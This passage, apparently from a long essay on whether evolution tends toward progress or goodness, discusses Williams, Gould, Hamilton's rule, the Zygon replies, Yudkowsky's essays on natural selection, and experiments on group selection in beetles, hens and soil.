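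Several commenters defended Gould. A baseball fan who had read *Full House* the year before pointed out that only about a third of it concerns evolution. He had taken its target to be the popular picture of a ladder of life, not professional opinion. He had believed in the ladder himself and was glad to be corrected. The economist Barkley Rosser said that Gould discussed Williams at length and with great respect in *The Structure of Evolutionary Theory* (2002). Yudkowsky borrowed the book and found Williams in the index but not in the table of contents. What he had time to read did not change his mind.

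Another commenter made the more damaging point that biologists remember *Adaptation and Natural Selection* mainly for its great influence on how they decide whether a trait is an adaptation, rather than for its argument about information. Williams used the example of a flying fish, which must return to the water to live. Gravity brings it down anyway, so it would be silly to look for an adaptation that does this. If the "Williams revolution" was about this, its success does not show that biologists also accepted a ceiling on complexity.

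The claim that the question was settled by 1996 is hard to defend. Gould himself wrote of mechanical improvement in animal groups as late as 1970, and McShea was still devising tests for a trend in complexity in 1994. A doctoral student in evolutionary biology who joined the discussion in 2026 mentioned *Evolution Extended*, a 1994 collection in which Edward O. Wilson and Francisco Ayala both defend progress, and said that courses still present Gould as taking part in an ongoing debate about whether evolution is progressive. Yudkowsky's argument that Gould should have told his readers about Williams is stronger.

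Gould and Williams also rejected progress for different reasons, which partly conflict. In Gould's random walk, nothing pushes lineages toward complexity, but nothing limits it either, so the most complex organisms can keep getting more complex. Williams's balance does limit complexity, but as Yudkowsky noted against Gould, a genome that starts far below equilibrium will tend to gain adaptations faster than it loses them. The early rise of complexity would then be a driven trend, though a temporary one. Williams's argument is therefore compatible with Cause for the early history of life and is evidence against Continuation, while Gould's is evidence against Cause but compatible with the possibility that some lineage or other may set new records indefinitely.

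Both men could still be right if they were talking about different quantities. Robin Hanson asked in the comments whether kinds of complexity other than the number of bits in the genome were still open to argument. Yudkowsky replied, without giving the evidence, that Williams had made his case for several kinds, including the complexity of bodies. The modest claim hardly depends on who is right, because complexity can fail to rise on either account.

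A commenter named Adam Ierymenko thought the dispute was irrelevant because a limit on complexity need not limit progress. Engineers often improve a machine by removing parts, and evolution can do the same by disabling a gene that has become harmful. He was right that fitness can rise while complexity falls, as it did in the barnacle *Sacculina*. But becoming better at leaving offspring is an improvement only by that standard, which Williams came to consider terrible.

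### From Huxley's indifference to Williams's "gross immorality"

Thomas Huxley gave *Evolution and Ethics* as the Romanes Lecture at Oxford in 1893 and published it with a long introduction the following year. Earlier in his career he had expected evolution and social progress to converge, but now he thought they worked against each other. In his view, the "cosmic process" preserves whoever happens to be fittest in the circumstances, while ethics requires people to restrain themselves and help their fellows, and aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". Huxley recognized the paradox that the moral sense by which people condemn the cosmic process is also a product of it.

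Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, took Huxley's side but thought he had been too mild. Huxley had imagined the human conscience trying the cosmos and convicting it only of "moral indifference". Williams found this inconsistent, since indifference hardly deserves a conviction, and changed the wording to condemn "the gross immorality of nature". He attributed Huxley's restraint partly to a poor grasp of natural selection and partly to English understatement. The essay appeared with four replies in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science.

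When Williams called natural selection immoral, he meant that its results are bad, not that anyone planned the suffering in nature or is to blame for it. He compared himself with pacifists, who call war immoral because it regularly produces results they find repugnant, even when no one started it out of conscious wickedness. He also thought it mattered whether a victim dies by lightning or by snakebite. Lightning is an accident, but a rattlesnake's fangs and venom are so well suited to killing that he was willing to call them weapons, although selection alone produced them. Even if physical nature is indifferent, living nature contains adaptations for doing harm.

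### Hamilton's rule and three sources of generosity

Williams argued that since the 1960s biologists had found unflattering explanations for animal behaviour that seems to offer plenty of evidence against his view. This behaviour includes feeding young, grooming one another and giving alarm calls when a predator approaches.

The most important came from William Hamilton in 1964. A gene can spread when its carrier helps relatives, because relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene. Hamilton therefore widened the definition of fitness to include an individual's effects on the reproduction of its relatives, and called the result inclusive fitness. Selection favours helping a relative when

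$$rB>C.$$

Here $B$ is the benefit to the relative and $C$ is the cost to the helper, both measured in expected reproduction. The coefficient of relationship, $r$, is the chance that the relative shares a given gene with the helper because they inherited it from the same source. It is one half for a parent and child and one quarter for an aunt and nephew.

Williams imagined a female with one item of food and two hungry relatives, a daughter and a nephew. The daughter's benefit counts for half and the nephew's for a quarter, so selection favours feeding the nephew only if the food would do him more than twice as much good. If the daughter's benefit is 1, feeding her is worth 0.5, while feeding the nephew is worth 0.75 if he would benefit three times as much and 0.375 if he would benefit one and a half times as much. By the same arithmetic, selection would favour the female accepting up to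 a 50% risk of death to save her father but only up to 25% to save her nephew, provided that all of them have the same prospects of future reproduction and the rescue is sure to work.

Animals don't make these calculations consciously. Williams warned that when he wrote of how an individual "ought" to treat her father, he was predicting how she would react to the signs that normally go with fatherhood. The ability to have children also matters, not just relatedness. A mother past childbearing and her adolescent daughter are equally related to each other, but the mother is more generous to her daughter than the daughter is to her, because the daughter can still have children.

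Nepotism of this kind was the most common of the three explanations Williams gave for apparent generosity. Alarm calls in ground squirrels and their relatives, which once seemed to serve the whole group, are a good example. Any benefit to other neighbours is incidental. Field studies found that the callers are mainly animals of the age and sex most likely to have close kin nearby, and that they are more likely to call when kin are present.

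Manipulation is another explanation. A snapper swims toward an anglerfish because the anglerfish's lure looks like food, and a low-ranking monkey gives up its feeding place because a dominant one threatens it. Manipulation need not harm anyone. A hen's calls make her chicks behave in ways that serve her genetic interests and usually theirs too.

The remaining explanation is reciprocity, where each side gives up less than it can expect to get back. An ant protects an aphid and later feeds on its secretions. Two hyenas attacking a wildebeest calf together are more than twice as likely to succeed as one, and the calf is big enough for several. But cheats can ruin such arrangements. Suppose a herd would be safer if every member called out on seeing a predator, but calling attracts the predator's attention. An animal that listens to the others and keeps quiet will survive better than the callers,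 so calling never spreads, however much the herd would gain.

Williams defined selfishness by the replication of an animal's own genes. By that definition, a mother who dies for her young may be perfectly selfish, but it does not follow that she cares only about herself. Hamilton's rule is compatible with Wright's inference that love was likely to evolve, and even helps to explain it. But the rule also poses a problem for Wright, because whether selection favors giving or withholding help depends on relatedness and reproductive prospects, not on need or desert.

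Some biologists thought that selection among groups could produce kinder results than selection among individuals. Williams replied that if some populations succeed by driving others to extinction, admiring them for it amounts to preferring systematic genocide to random murder.

### Infanticide and cannibalism

Williams then gave examples of plainly harmful behaviour. The best known is infanticide among langurs, monkeys that often live in groups of related females with one dominant male. When a new male drives out the old one, he tries to kill the infants that are still nursing. Nursing delays ovulation, so a mother who loses her infant can soon conceive again, and the new male becomes the father. The mother loses far more than the little time he gains, but he is bigger and stronger. Her mother, sisters and older daughters may help her fight him, since they are also related to the infant.

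If killing infants raises a male langur's fitness even slightly, a mother benefits genetically from having a son who does it in another female's group, so females cannot evolve a general resistance to it. Williams wrote that such conflicts are settled "strictly on a might-makes-right basis", without regard to net harm or benefit. A process that maximised the total welfare of langurs, or even their number, would not work this way.

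Killing within a species is common elsewhere too. In one colony of ground squirrels, other members of the species killed about 8% of the young. In a prairie dog colony, infanticide affected nearly half the litters, and the killers were sometimes close relatives. Over three days, an observer recorded a black eagle chick attacking its smaller nestmate hundreds of times, until the nestmate died of wounds and starvation. Researchers who opened the stomachs of large walleye, a freshwater fish, found smaller walleye that had eaten still smaller ones, with at least four rounds of cannibalism in all.

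Williams tried to show how violent wild animals are by human standards. Houston, then apparently the most murderous big city in America, had an annual homicide rate of 0.0003 per person. Someone would have to watch ten residents for three centuries to have a good chance of seeing one murder, whereas observers who spend a thousand hours with almost any wild animal population tend to record deaths from fighting among neighbours. The comparison is loose because a field biologist may watch a hundred animals at once, but even that comes to only about eleven animal-years in a thousand hours, compared with three thousand person-years in Houston.

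Williams knew that examples chosen for their nastiness cannot show that nature is bad on balance, but he said he did not need them, since "the inescapable arithmetic of predation and parasitism" was enough. In a stable population, each parent leaves on average one offspring that survives to reproduce, so in a species that lays thousands of eggs, nearly all the young die early. Tennyson was troubled that nature brings only one seed in fifty to bear, and Williams remarked that for most species those would be extraordinarily good odds. How bad this is overall depends on which of these creatures can suffer, for how long, and how much enjoyment offsets the suffering, and Williams did not estimate any of these.

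### Four replies

In *Response to Williams*, the philosopher Michael Ruse (1988) accepted Williams's biology but rejected his moral verdict. Ruse maintained that the products of evolution are morally neutral, because right and wrong require a conscious being who judges and intends. If a rattlesnake strikes blindly, it is morally no different from lightning. He also presented Williams with a dilemma about the human moral sense. If it comes from outside biology, Williams has abandoned his own approach. If it comes from evolution and is good, then selfish genes can produce something good, and other products of evolution may be good as well.

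The theologian John Cobb objected that Williams's horror assumes that life is good. If life had no value, its destruction would be no cause for grief, and a nuclear war would be a convenient way to abolish the evils that Williams described. Cobb (1988), in *Befriending an Amoral Nature*, also argued that Williams had not named a better way to produce a rich living world. Pacifists, by contrast, can condemn war because they can recommend another way to settle conflicts. Cobb preferred to treat family feeling as a resource and wanted people to extend their sense of kinship to the whole human race.

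Ralph Burhoe, the founding editor of *Zygon*, was the most hopeful of the four and the closest to cosmic teleology. Burhoe (1988), in *On "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective" by George C. Williams*, drew on the mathematician Jacob Bronowski's idea of stratified stability. Random variation occasionally produces a stable arrangement, which persists and becomes the base for further variation, so matter climbs from one level of stability to the next. Bronowski compared this to a barb on the arrow of time that stops it from running backward. Burhoe applied the idea to atoms, organisms and societies, and thought that human culture lives in partnership with human genes, much as gut microbes do with termites. He used this partnership to explain altruism toward strangers, which he agreed genes alone would not produce. He concluded that people need not fight the cosmic process,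 since it made them and they are on its side.

The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, whose fieldwork on langurs Williams had used, agreed with him that nobody should look to nature for moral models. But Hrdy (1988), in *Comments on George Williams's Essay on Morality and Nature*, doubted that people could escape their evolutionary inheritance when they drew up their own moral systems. Among baboons, for example, a male who attacks a female because she once challenged his "special friend" is vindictive from the victim's point of view and loyal from the friend's. A female who mates with several males may seem to betray one of them, but she also makes her infants more likely to survive. Hrdy thought that human ideas of virtue are similarly biased. People find it admirable to nurture children but not tadpoles, and she expected few of them to rebel against their genes for long.

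### An accidental capability

Williams (1988), in *Reply to Comments on "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective"*, answered Ruse's dilemma by calling morality an "accidental capability", which selection produced, but not because it was moral. In the original essay, Williams had compared it to the human hand. Ancestors who swung through trees needed a hand that could grip a branch while the body turned beneath it, and that hand happens to be good for turning doorknobs. Similarly, brains that evolved for favouring relatives, striking bargains and seeing through rivals can also follow an argument for treating strangers fairly. He called selection "abysmally stupid" because it cannot foresee such uses. Yudkowsky later wrote several essays about this lack of foresight.

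As in the flying fish example, a trait can have a valuable effect without being an adaptation for it. According to Counterbalance, a website on science and religion, Ayala and Camilo Cela-Conde also regard morality as a by-product. But Ruse thinks the moral sense is an adaptation that exists because social animals that believe in right and wrong leave more offspring. The evidence in the *Zygon* exchange does not settle which view is right. Cooperation with people one meets repeatedly looks like an adaptation, while concern for distant strangers or for other species is easier to explain as a by-product.

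Williams's answer resolves the dilemma, because he can grant that evolution produced something good and still condemn the process, just as someone can condemn a war that led to better surgery. But his answer gives little reason to trust the moral sense itself, which he relies on throughout. If selection did not shape moral judgement to be correct, people need some other reason to trust it.

Williams was less fair to his critics when he complained that everyone except Hrdy thought evolution was good in general or on average. The complaint is accurate about Burhoe and partly accurate about Cobb, who valued what evolution had produced but declined to judge the process morally, but it is wrong about Ruse, who had explicitly said that the products of evolution are neutral.

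### Neutral, bad, or good on average

Calling nature neutral is defensible if it means that natural selection does not preserve things for being good or bad. Selection keeps whatever replicates, whether it is delightful, dreadful or neither. Everything Williams reported about langurs and alarm calls supports neutrality in this sense, and so do the more attractive facts that Wright and Cobb emphasised. It is implausible that nothing in nature is good or bad, since a langur infant's pain is bad for the infant whether or not anyone deserves blame.

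Williams went further and held that nature is bad. Supporting that claim requires weighing harms against benefits across an enormous number of lives and deciding which animals have experiences. Cobb's question about alternatives counts against calling nature "immoral", but it doesn't refute the claim that nature is bad, because an earthquake is bad even when nothing could have prevented it. Cobb's point about the goodness of life is stronger, since Williams never explained how much animals' enjoyment should count against their suffering and early death.

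For its premise about value, the progress argument needs Burhoe's position that evolution is good on average or in the long run. His evidence for it concerns stability, but stable arrangements include parasites and tyrannies. If each new level of stability prevents a return to the one below, there may be a driven trend toward more elaborate arrangements. Williams replied that neither an arrowhead nor a barb is any encouragement unless the arrow is heading in the right direction. He also suspected Burhoe of confusing evolution with the growth of an embryo. Feedback corrects disturbances to an embryo's growth and brings it back on course, whereas a disturbance to evolution sends it somewhere else.

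The modest claim, that evolution need not tend toward anything valuable, requires only that selection does not sort by value. If it doesn't, valuable outcomes depend on value happening to coincide with fitness, which nothing guarantees. Someone can accept this and still agree with Cobb that four billion years of evolution have produced a world well worth having. They also don't have to settle whether a gazelle's life contains more pleasure than fear.

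The gap between "is" and "ought" is a problem for all three positions. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the change. A description of what selection favours contains no moral terms, so no moral conclusion follows from it without a moral premise. G. E. Moore later used the name "naturalistic fallacy" for defining goodness as some natural property, such as being more evolved. Writers on evolution use the term loosely for any step from the natural to the good. Burhoe took such a step when he argued that the selfishness of genes is good because self-maintenance is physically necessary for them. Being necessary for survival makes something good only if survival is good no matter what survives.

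Ruse accused Williams of the same mistake in reverse, of deriving what is wrong from the facts of evolution. The accusation is only partly right. Williams commits no fallacy when he condemns infanticide, because he starts from a moral premise, that it is bad to inflict pain and death, and uses biology only to show how often this happens. But he also advised people to be suspicious of attitudes that grow out of family life and group loyalty, on the ground that these "must be there to serve the enemy's cause, not ours". That argument does infer a feeling's worth from its origin. A parent's love may exist because it once helped genes to spread, and it may still be among the best things in the world. Its origin is a reason not to treat the feeling as proof of a moral rule. Williams's quotations from the philosopher Peter Singer support only this weaker conclusion.

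Williams did not expect cultural evolution to produce better results than genetic evolution. He argued that songs, fashions and cults also spread because they are good at spreading, and that cigarette smoking had spread through many populations faster than sound public health practices. He conceded that people, unlike natural selection, can sometimes foresee the consequences of what they adopt, but he wrote in his reply that superior morality is less likely to prevail than superior economics or military technology. This forecast about competition between societies is a step toward the strong claim, and the only evidence he gave for it was the example of tobacco.

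## A process with no one to appeal to: Yudkowsky's essays on evolution

Most of the harms that Williams described benefit somebody. The langur that kills an infant becomes a father sooner, and the cannibal gets a meal. Eliezer Yudkowsky was more interested in suffering that benefits nobody. He wrote about it in November 2007, in a series of short essays on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with Robin Hanson. The essays rely heavily on Williams and include the attack on Gould.

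### The missing kindnesses

Yudkowsky begins *An Alien God* with the appearance of purpose in nature. Before Darwin, the theologian William Paley argued that anyone who finds a watch can infer a watchmaker. Yudkowsky replies that nature looks like the work of many designers who disagree. A fox's jaws are suited to catching rabbits, and a rabbit's legs to escaping foxes. Nobody designing a toaster oven would add one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it out. On this evidence, he jokes, a crowd of rival gods is a better hypothesis than a single benevolent one.

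Natural selection explains the conflict without any gods, but Yudkowsky thought that many people who accept the word "evolution" still imagine a designer, whose features could be useful to anyone. Williams had remarked that many non-biologists think the rattlesnake has a rattle for their benefit. For a rattle to evolve, genes that build better rattles have to become more common among rattlesnakes because of those rattles. The rattle may have this effect by stopping large animals from treading on the snake. Hikers benefit from the warning too, but their benefit doesn't by itself make any rattlesnake gene more common.

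Selection acts separately in each breeding population, so fox genes replace other fox genes and rabbit genes replace other rabbit genes. There is no overall total in which the rabbits' losses count against the foxes' gains. Yudkowsky therefore wrote that there are as many "evolutions" as reproducing populations.

Ichneumon wasps sting a caterpillar to paralyse it, and their larvae then eat it alive. Darwin said he could not persuade himself that a good and all-powerful God had designed these wasps. Yudkowsky pointed out that the wasp could also anaesthetise the caterpillar with almost no disadvantage to itself. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. Since they will have no more calves, a quick and painless death would not reduce their reproduction. A designer who cared even slightly about animals would have provided both the anaesthetic and the painless death. These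 cases are a clearer test of benevolence than infanticide among langurs, where a defender of nature could say that some other benefit outweighed the harm.

Selection does not favor relief for the elephants because a mutation that slightly dulled the pain of starvation in old age would not change how many calves its carriers leave. It could spread only by genetic drift. A particular mutation with no effect on reproduction becomes universal in a population about once every $1/\mu$ generations, where $\mu$ is the rate at which it arises. If $\mu$ is $10^{-8}$, that means 100 million generations, or 2.5 billion years for animals with 25-year generations. A working system of pain relief would need many such changes, and new mutations would damage the first ones long before the last arrived.

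A mechanism that gave elephants a gentle death would probably reduce their reproduction slightly, because it might sometimes go off in a young animal. Selection would then remove it. Pain relief does evolve where it is useful. Many animals feel less pain while fleeing or fighting, which helps those that survive, and a dying animal may get some relief from the same mechanism by accident.

If a person were responsible for the elephants, he would be easy to persuade, since he would lose nothing by agreeing. But with evolution, Yudkowsky wrote, "There's no one to argue with." He compared evolution to Azathoth, the "blind idiot God" at the centre of everything in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, because evolution made living things without having a mind.

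Yudkowsky still considered evolution closer to a god than to chance. Mutations are random, but selection among them is not, and over many generations selection can produce an eye. He thought the theologians were nearer the truth than the people before Darwin who believed that mice arose spontaneously from straw and dirty shirts, because the theologians at least saw that something had to shape living things.

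### Persuasion mistaken for prediction

*An Alien God* also claims that people reason about evolution as if they were asking a boss for a favour. Someone who wants a favour looks for a reason the boss will accept, which need not be his own reason. Similarly, a person who would like elephants to die in peace looks for ways a peaceful death might help the herd's genes, finds one that sounds convincing, and calls it a prediction. The argument might persuade an overseer who cared about fitness and had no objection to kindness. But evolution has no overseer, and a good argument for a gene does not help it leave more copies.

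The person went wrong in choosing his hypothesis. Thousands of changes might raise an elephant's fitness, and he examined only one, which he picked for a reason unrelated to fitness. Even if each step of his argument is plausible, he has little reason to expect that particular change to happen.

In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky applied this diagnosis to a real controversy. Until the mid-1960s, some serious biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards and Warder Allee, believed that predators limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Selection among individuals works against such restraint, because a fox that holds back leaves fewer cubs. So these biologists appealed to group selection, in which whole groups survive or die out. If foxes lived in mostly separate groups, the restrained groups might avoid famine and send out colonists to replace those that starved.

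Yudkowsky accepted that this is mathematically possible, but thought it very difficult. Unrestrained foxes in the same group eat the rabbits that the restrained ones spare, and raise more cubs on them. A gene for restraint can survive only if enough of the benefit goes to other foxes that carry it:

$$\frac{C}{B}<F_{ST}.$$

Here $C$ is the cost to the fox that holds back, $B$ is the benefit to others, and $F_{ST}$ is the average relatedness between a fox and the neighbours who benefit. This is Hamilton's rule rearranged, with neighbours in place of known relatives. Suppose restraint means a fox raises one fewer cub but saves enough rabbits for its neighbours to raise four more. Then $C/B$ is 0.25, so the average neighbour has to be more closely related to the fox than a nephew is.

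Yudkowsky cited a simulation in which altruism lowers an animal's fitness by 3% and all-altruist groups do twice as well as groups with no altruists. Each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups fill 20% of the places left by deaths. Altruists and selfish animals then coexist. The altruists die out if the groups have 50 members or if altruism lowers fitness by 6%. If the benefit of altruism is halved, they die out or become a small minority. If altruism lowers fitness by more than 10%, altruists can survive only in groups of about five.

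What finally decided the matter, by his account, was observation. Predators did not restrain their breeding, and populations of predators and prey crash all the time. (He admitted that he had forgotten which species the dispute was about.)

Many animals do have fewer young than they could. Commenters on the essay mentioned lions and elephants, as well as rabbits that reabsorb their embryos under stress. Yudkowsky replied, following Williams, that such animals are usually doing what is best for their own reproduction. A parent that produces four large eggs may raise more young than one that produces eight small ones, and it gives nothing up for the group.

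That explanation is a good one, but it also suggests a more respectable origin for the group selectionists' idea than Yudkowsky allowed. He said that they began with a beautiful picture of harmony and then looked for a mechanism, but he offered no evidence of how Wynne-Edwards or the others reached their view, and small families did need an explanation. Not every theory of this kind involved gentle behaviour, either. The anthropologist John Tooby, a critic of group selection, recalls that Marvin Harris once explained warfare and male supremacy as a means of population control that selection among groups had favoured.

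One commenter objected that working backward from a conclusion is normal in mathematics, where people often sense that a result is true before they can prove it. Another answered that a proof settles the question. In biology it is easy to find a good argument for something false, so someone who searches for arguments on one side learns very little.

### Wade's beetles

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created the conditions group selection needs in the laboratory. He kept separate populations of the flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum* and selected among them every 37 days, as he reported in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (Wade 1976). In one treatment he bred from the populations with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. In a control series he did not select among populations, so selection acted only on the individuals within each.

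The treatments diverged within three or four generations, and at times differed from the controls by more than 200%. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014) reports that after nine rounds of selection, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. Meanwhile, the controls had fallen from over 200 adults to about 50, which Wade attributed to strong selection among individuals. Goldsby and colleagues suggest that selection among individuals can conflict with selection among populations because a cannibal has an advantage over other beetles in its own population, but a population full of cannibals is likely to be small.

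Yudkowsky reported that Wade had selected for small populations of beetles and got adults that ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. Yudkowsky called the result "massively obvious in retrospect". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did not find this result in the paper that Yudkowsky cites, as he explains in *Deep atheism and AI risk* (2024). According to Carlsmith, the chart on the last page shows that beetles from the small populations ate fewer eggs and larvae than the controls did, and about as many as beetles from the large populations. He saw nothing about female larvae, but allowed that the finding might come from another paper.

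Goldsby and colleagues, however, state that cannibalism was higher where Wade selected for small populations and lower where he selected for large ones. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, but Wade's own explanation partly resolves the conflict. Selection for small size produced varied responses because a population can stay small in many ways. Changes in fertility, development time, body weight and cannibalism all contributed. Some of the small populations became more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs, so the average level of cannibalism could still have been unremarkable.

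Yudkowsky was wrong to present cannibalism as the general result, and his detail about female larvae has no visible support in the paper. He was also wrong to say that selection for small populations would "of course" not reduce breeding, since in some populations it did. The experiment still supports a more limited lesson, that someone who wanted populations to stay small and thought only of restraint would have missed cannibalism. But Yudkowsky's mistake also shows that the bias he described can work in the opposite direction, since a person who expects nature to be horrible may accept a horrible result without checking it.

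### A gene that spreads while doing harm

In *Evolving to Extinction* (2007), Yudkowsky attacked the common belief that evolution works for the good of the species. Some genes spread even though they harm their species. A commenter on the group selection essay mentioned one such gene in mice. A male with one copy passes it on in about 90% of his sperm instead of the usual half, but an embryo that gets two copies dies.

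Let $h$ be the share of adults that carry one copy, and suppose that carriers are otherwise healthy, that mating is random and that females pass the gene on at the normal rate. Then $h/2$ of all eggs and $0.9h$ of all sperm contain it. A fraction $0.45h^2$ of embryos receive two copies and die, and the share of carriers among the survivors is

$$h'=\frac{1.4h-0.9h^2}{1-0.45h^2}.$$

While the gene is rare, its share grows by about 40% per generation. If one adult in a thousand carries it at first, more than half do after 25 generations. The gene stops spreading when two thirds of adults carry it, and from then on one embryo in five dies each generation. If each couple would otherwise have raised 2.4 young to adulthood, they now raise 1.92, and the population shrinks until it disappears. If food limits the population, the survivors may make up the loss, because fewer young compete for food.

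The commenter thought that only group selection could explain why such a gene hasn't wiped out mice. In this simple model, the death of embryos with two copies is enough to stop the gene from taking over, so group selection isn't needed. A gene without that limit could spread until the population ran out of females. For example, if a gene on a male's Y chromosome disabled all his sperm that carry an X, he would have only sons, and all of them would inherit it.

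Similar genes occur in worms and beetles. A *Medea* element in a mother kills the offspring that do not inherit it, so it becomes more common among the survivors while the family gets smaller. The review *Tribolium beetles as a model system in evolution and ecology* credits Wade and Beeman with showing that such a selfish element spreads in proportion to the strength of its effect. Competition among groups can work against it. *Parental-effect gene-drive elements under partial selfing* describes nematode worms that live in short-lived habitat patches, where heavily affected patches grow more slowly and take longer to send out colonists.

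### How human values came about

If evolution selects only for reproduction, it may seem strange that it produced people who care about so much else. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asked why humans do not simply want to maximise their inclusive fitness. A creature with that single goal could eat because it knew that food leads to descendants. It would give up sweets as soon as they became harmful and would have no reason to use condoms.

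Such a creature is possible in principle, but natural selection could not easily produce one. For most of the history of nervous systems, no animal could have understood the link between eating fat in autumn and having young the next summer. Selection instead favoured brains that found certain things rewarding. An animal tastes an apple as it eats it, so it can learn from the taste, and in the ancestral environment that taste correlated with later reproduction. This is how animals came to enjoy food, sex, status and the company of their allies.

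When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of what they already enjoyed. That took a much smaller change than rebuilding their motives around a concept nobody had yet formulated. A human engineer might have replaced the old rewards with one explicit goal, but selection cannot redesign a whole system at once. Eventually the rewards no longer reliably led to reproduction, and evolution's single criterion splintered into what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". People now seek chocolate, contraception and the music of Bach.

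The account resembles Williams's view of morality as an accidental capability, but covers almost everything people want. It fits some cases better than others. A parent's love for a child is an adaptation in the ordinary sense, because parents who felt it raised more children. The by-product is that people can also love an adopted child who doesn't share their genes. Enjoyment of Bach is further from anything that ever increased reproduction, although we can only guess at its exact origin.

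Yudkowsky was glad of the result. He asked whether anyone would want to fill a billion galaxies with maximally efficient replicators, and he did not think the mindless origin of our taste for novelty and beauty was a reason to distrust it. In the progress argument, then, Value can be true of the human past by accident. Love and music exist because selection built motives crudely, and the crudeness may not last. Yudkowsky supposed that another billion years of natural selection might produce creatures that cared only about fitness. He compared them with the aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*, who evolved biologically for too long and became obsessed with outbreeding one another. This possibility casts doubt on Continuation, though Yudkowsky did not estimate how strong or steady the selection would have to be.

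### From evolution to physics

*Beyond the Reach of God* (2008) extends the point from living things to the universe as a whole. Yudkowsky wrote it for people who no longer believe in God but still assume there is some limit to how badly things can go. He asked them to consider a universe that runs on simple mathematical rules, such as mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which is a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

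A large enough grid can carry out any computation, so suppose it contains creatures who can suffer. Whether a tyrant tortures them or a disaster kills them all depends only on the starting pattern and the two rules, neither of which includes any condition about suffering. The rules determine the next pattern, even when it is worse than the last and the creatures don't deserve it. Yudkowsky claims that the real universe is like this too, with more complicated laws but no exception for unbearable outcomes.

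Physics does rule out some terrible things, such as a fire that burns somebody forever without fuel, and for the same reason it rules out a pleasant hearth that never needs wood. A theist can reject the comparison, because a God who made the laws could also suspend them, but someone without that belief has to explain what else would intervene.

*Beyond the Reach of God* supports the claim that undirected processes could turn out badly, but not that they probably will. Carlsmith, who discusses Yudkowsky's wider distrust of nature under the name "deep atheism", separates the claim that reality could be as bad as the evidence allows from the claim that it probably is. He points out that someone who forms beliefs strictly by evidence might look around and conclude that he is in little danger. Watching for threats also takes time and effort, so the bare possibility of disaster doesn't show how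 much watching is worthwhile.

### Cooperation and the defenders of group selection

Yudkowsky's examples are mostly unpleasant, but parental care, cooperation and sympathy also evolved, and a fair test has to include them. Group selection, which this section has so far treated as a mistake, has serious defenders in a newer form called multilevel selection, in which selection acts on individuals and groups at the same time. If groups of kind animals regularly beat groups of selfish ones, evolution might favour kindness.

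Darwin had a version of this idea. According to *What's Good for the Group* in *Scientific American*, he suggested that a moral man might do no better than an immoral one, but that a tribe of moral men would have an advantage over other tribes. In *Rethinking the Theoretical Foundation of Sociobiology*, the biologists David Sloan Wilson and Edward O. Wilson urged their colleagues to reconsider the 1960s rejection of group selection. The psychologist Steven Pinker replied to the new group selectionists in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) that their idea makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it.

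David Sloan Wilson's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, on the website Prosocial World, describes evidence from hens. William Muir, an animal breeder at Purdue University, wanted hens that laid more eggs. When he bred from the most productive hen in each cage, egg production fell, because those hens had done well by attacking their cagemates. When he bred from all the hens in the most productive cages, production rose by 160% in six generations, and the hens were peaceful. Some biologists called this kin selection because the cages held sisters. Wilson answers that the cages held sisters under both methods, so that can't explain the difference. He agrees that relatedness mattered in one way, by making some cages much more aggressive than others, which gave Muir differences between cages to select on.

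Laboratory success does not show that group selection is important in nature. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, a study of quail, group selection works best when groups are small and made up of close relatives, few individuals migrate, and failed groups leave no survivors. Most biologists think that these conditions are too rare to explain much cooperation. Wilson disagrees, because in experiments groups come to differ even when they start out nearly identical. He and his student William Swenson grew plants in pots of sterilised soil, adding to each pot six grams of soil from one thoroughly mixed batch. The pots began with almost the same microbes but soon diverged, and some grew a mat of algae. Wilson and Swenson started the next round of pots with soil from under the largest or the smallest plants, and in this way bred soils that made plants large or small.

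Yudkowsky accepted that group selection can happen. In the comments on his essay, he called the theory's basic equation a tautology and agreed that experimenters can produce the effect in a laboratory. He doubted that group selection in nature is strong and lasting enough to build complex adaptations in which animals make large sacrifices. He set aside cases where something else holds the group together, such as punishment of cheats or the shared genes of the cells in one body. His dispute with Wilson is therefore about how often and how strongly groups compete, which experiments with hens and soil cannot determine.

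If Wilson is right that group selection is common, it would favour whatever makes groups succeed. In Muir's cages this was peace, because fighting reduced the number of eggs. In Wade's small populations it was sometimes cannibalism. Darwin's moral tribes succeed at the expense of other tribes, helped by courage in war as well as fairness at home.

Even where kindness helps the group, selection need not favour the kindest individuals. In *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, Eldakar and Gallup (2011) put water striders in pools that differed in how aggressively the males pursued females. The less aggressive pools produced three times as many adults, while the most aggressive ones hardly grew. But when they compared individuals across all the pools, selection appeared to favour moderate aggression over either extreme.

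Evolution predictably produces kindness within a group under some common conditions. Where animals live long, recognise one another and have few young, parental care and returning favours often help them reproduce. This strengthens Wright's case that love was likely to evolve. It also counts against the strong claim, since billions of years of competition among living things have not eliminated care. But care depends on those conditions. A fish that lays thousands of eggs and leaves does well without caring for them, and mothers in some species eat their young. When kindness has no effect on reproduction, as with the starving elephants, natural selection does not favour it.

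The progress argument requires a tendency toward good that holds even when goodness brings no advantage, or at least ensures that goodness always will bring one. The evidence from cooperation supports neither. It gives a reason to expect kindness among future beings who live in families, meet repeatedly and depend on one another, but not among beings who can copy themselves or who never meet the same partner twice.

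## Selection at the edge of an expanding civilisation: Hanson's model

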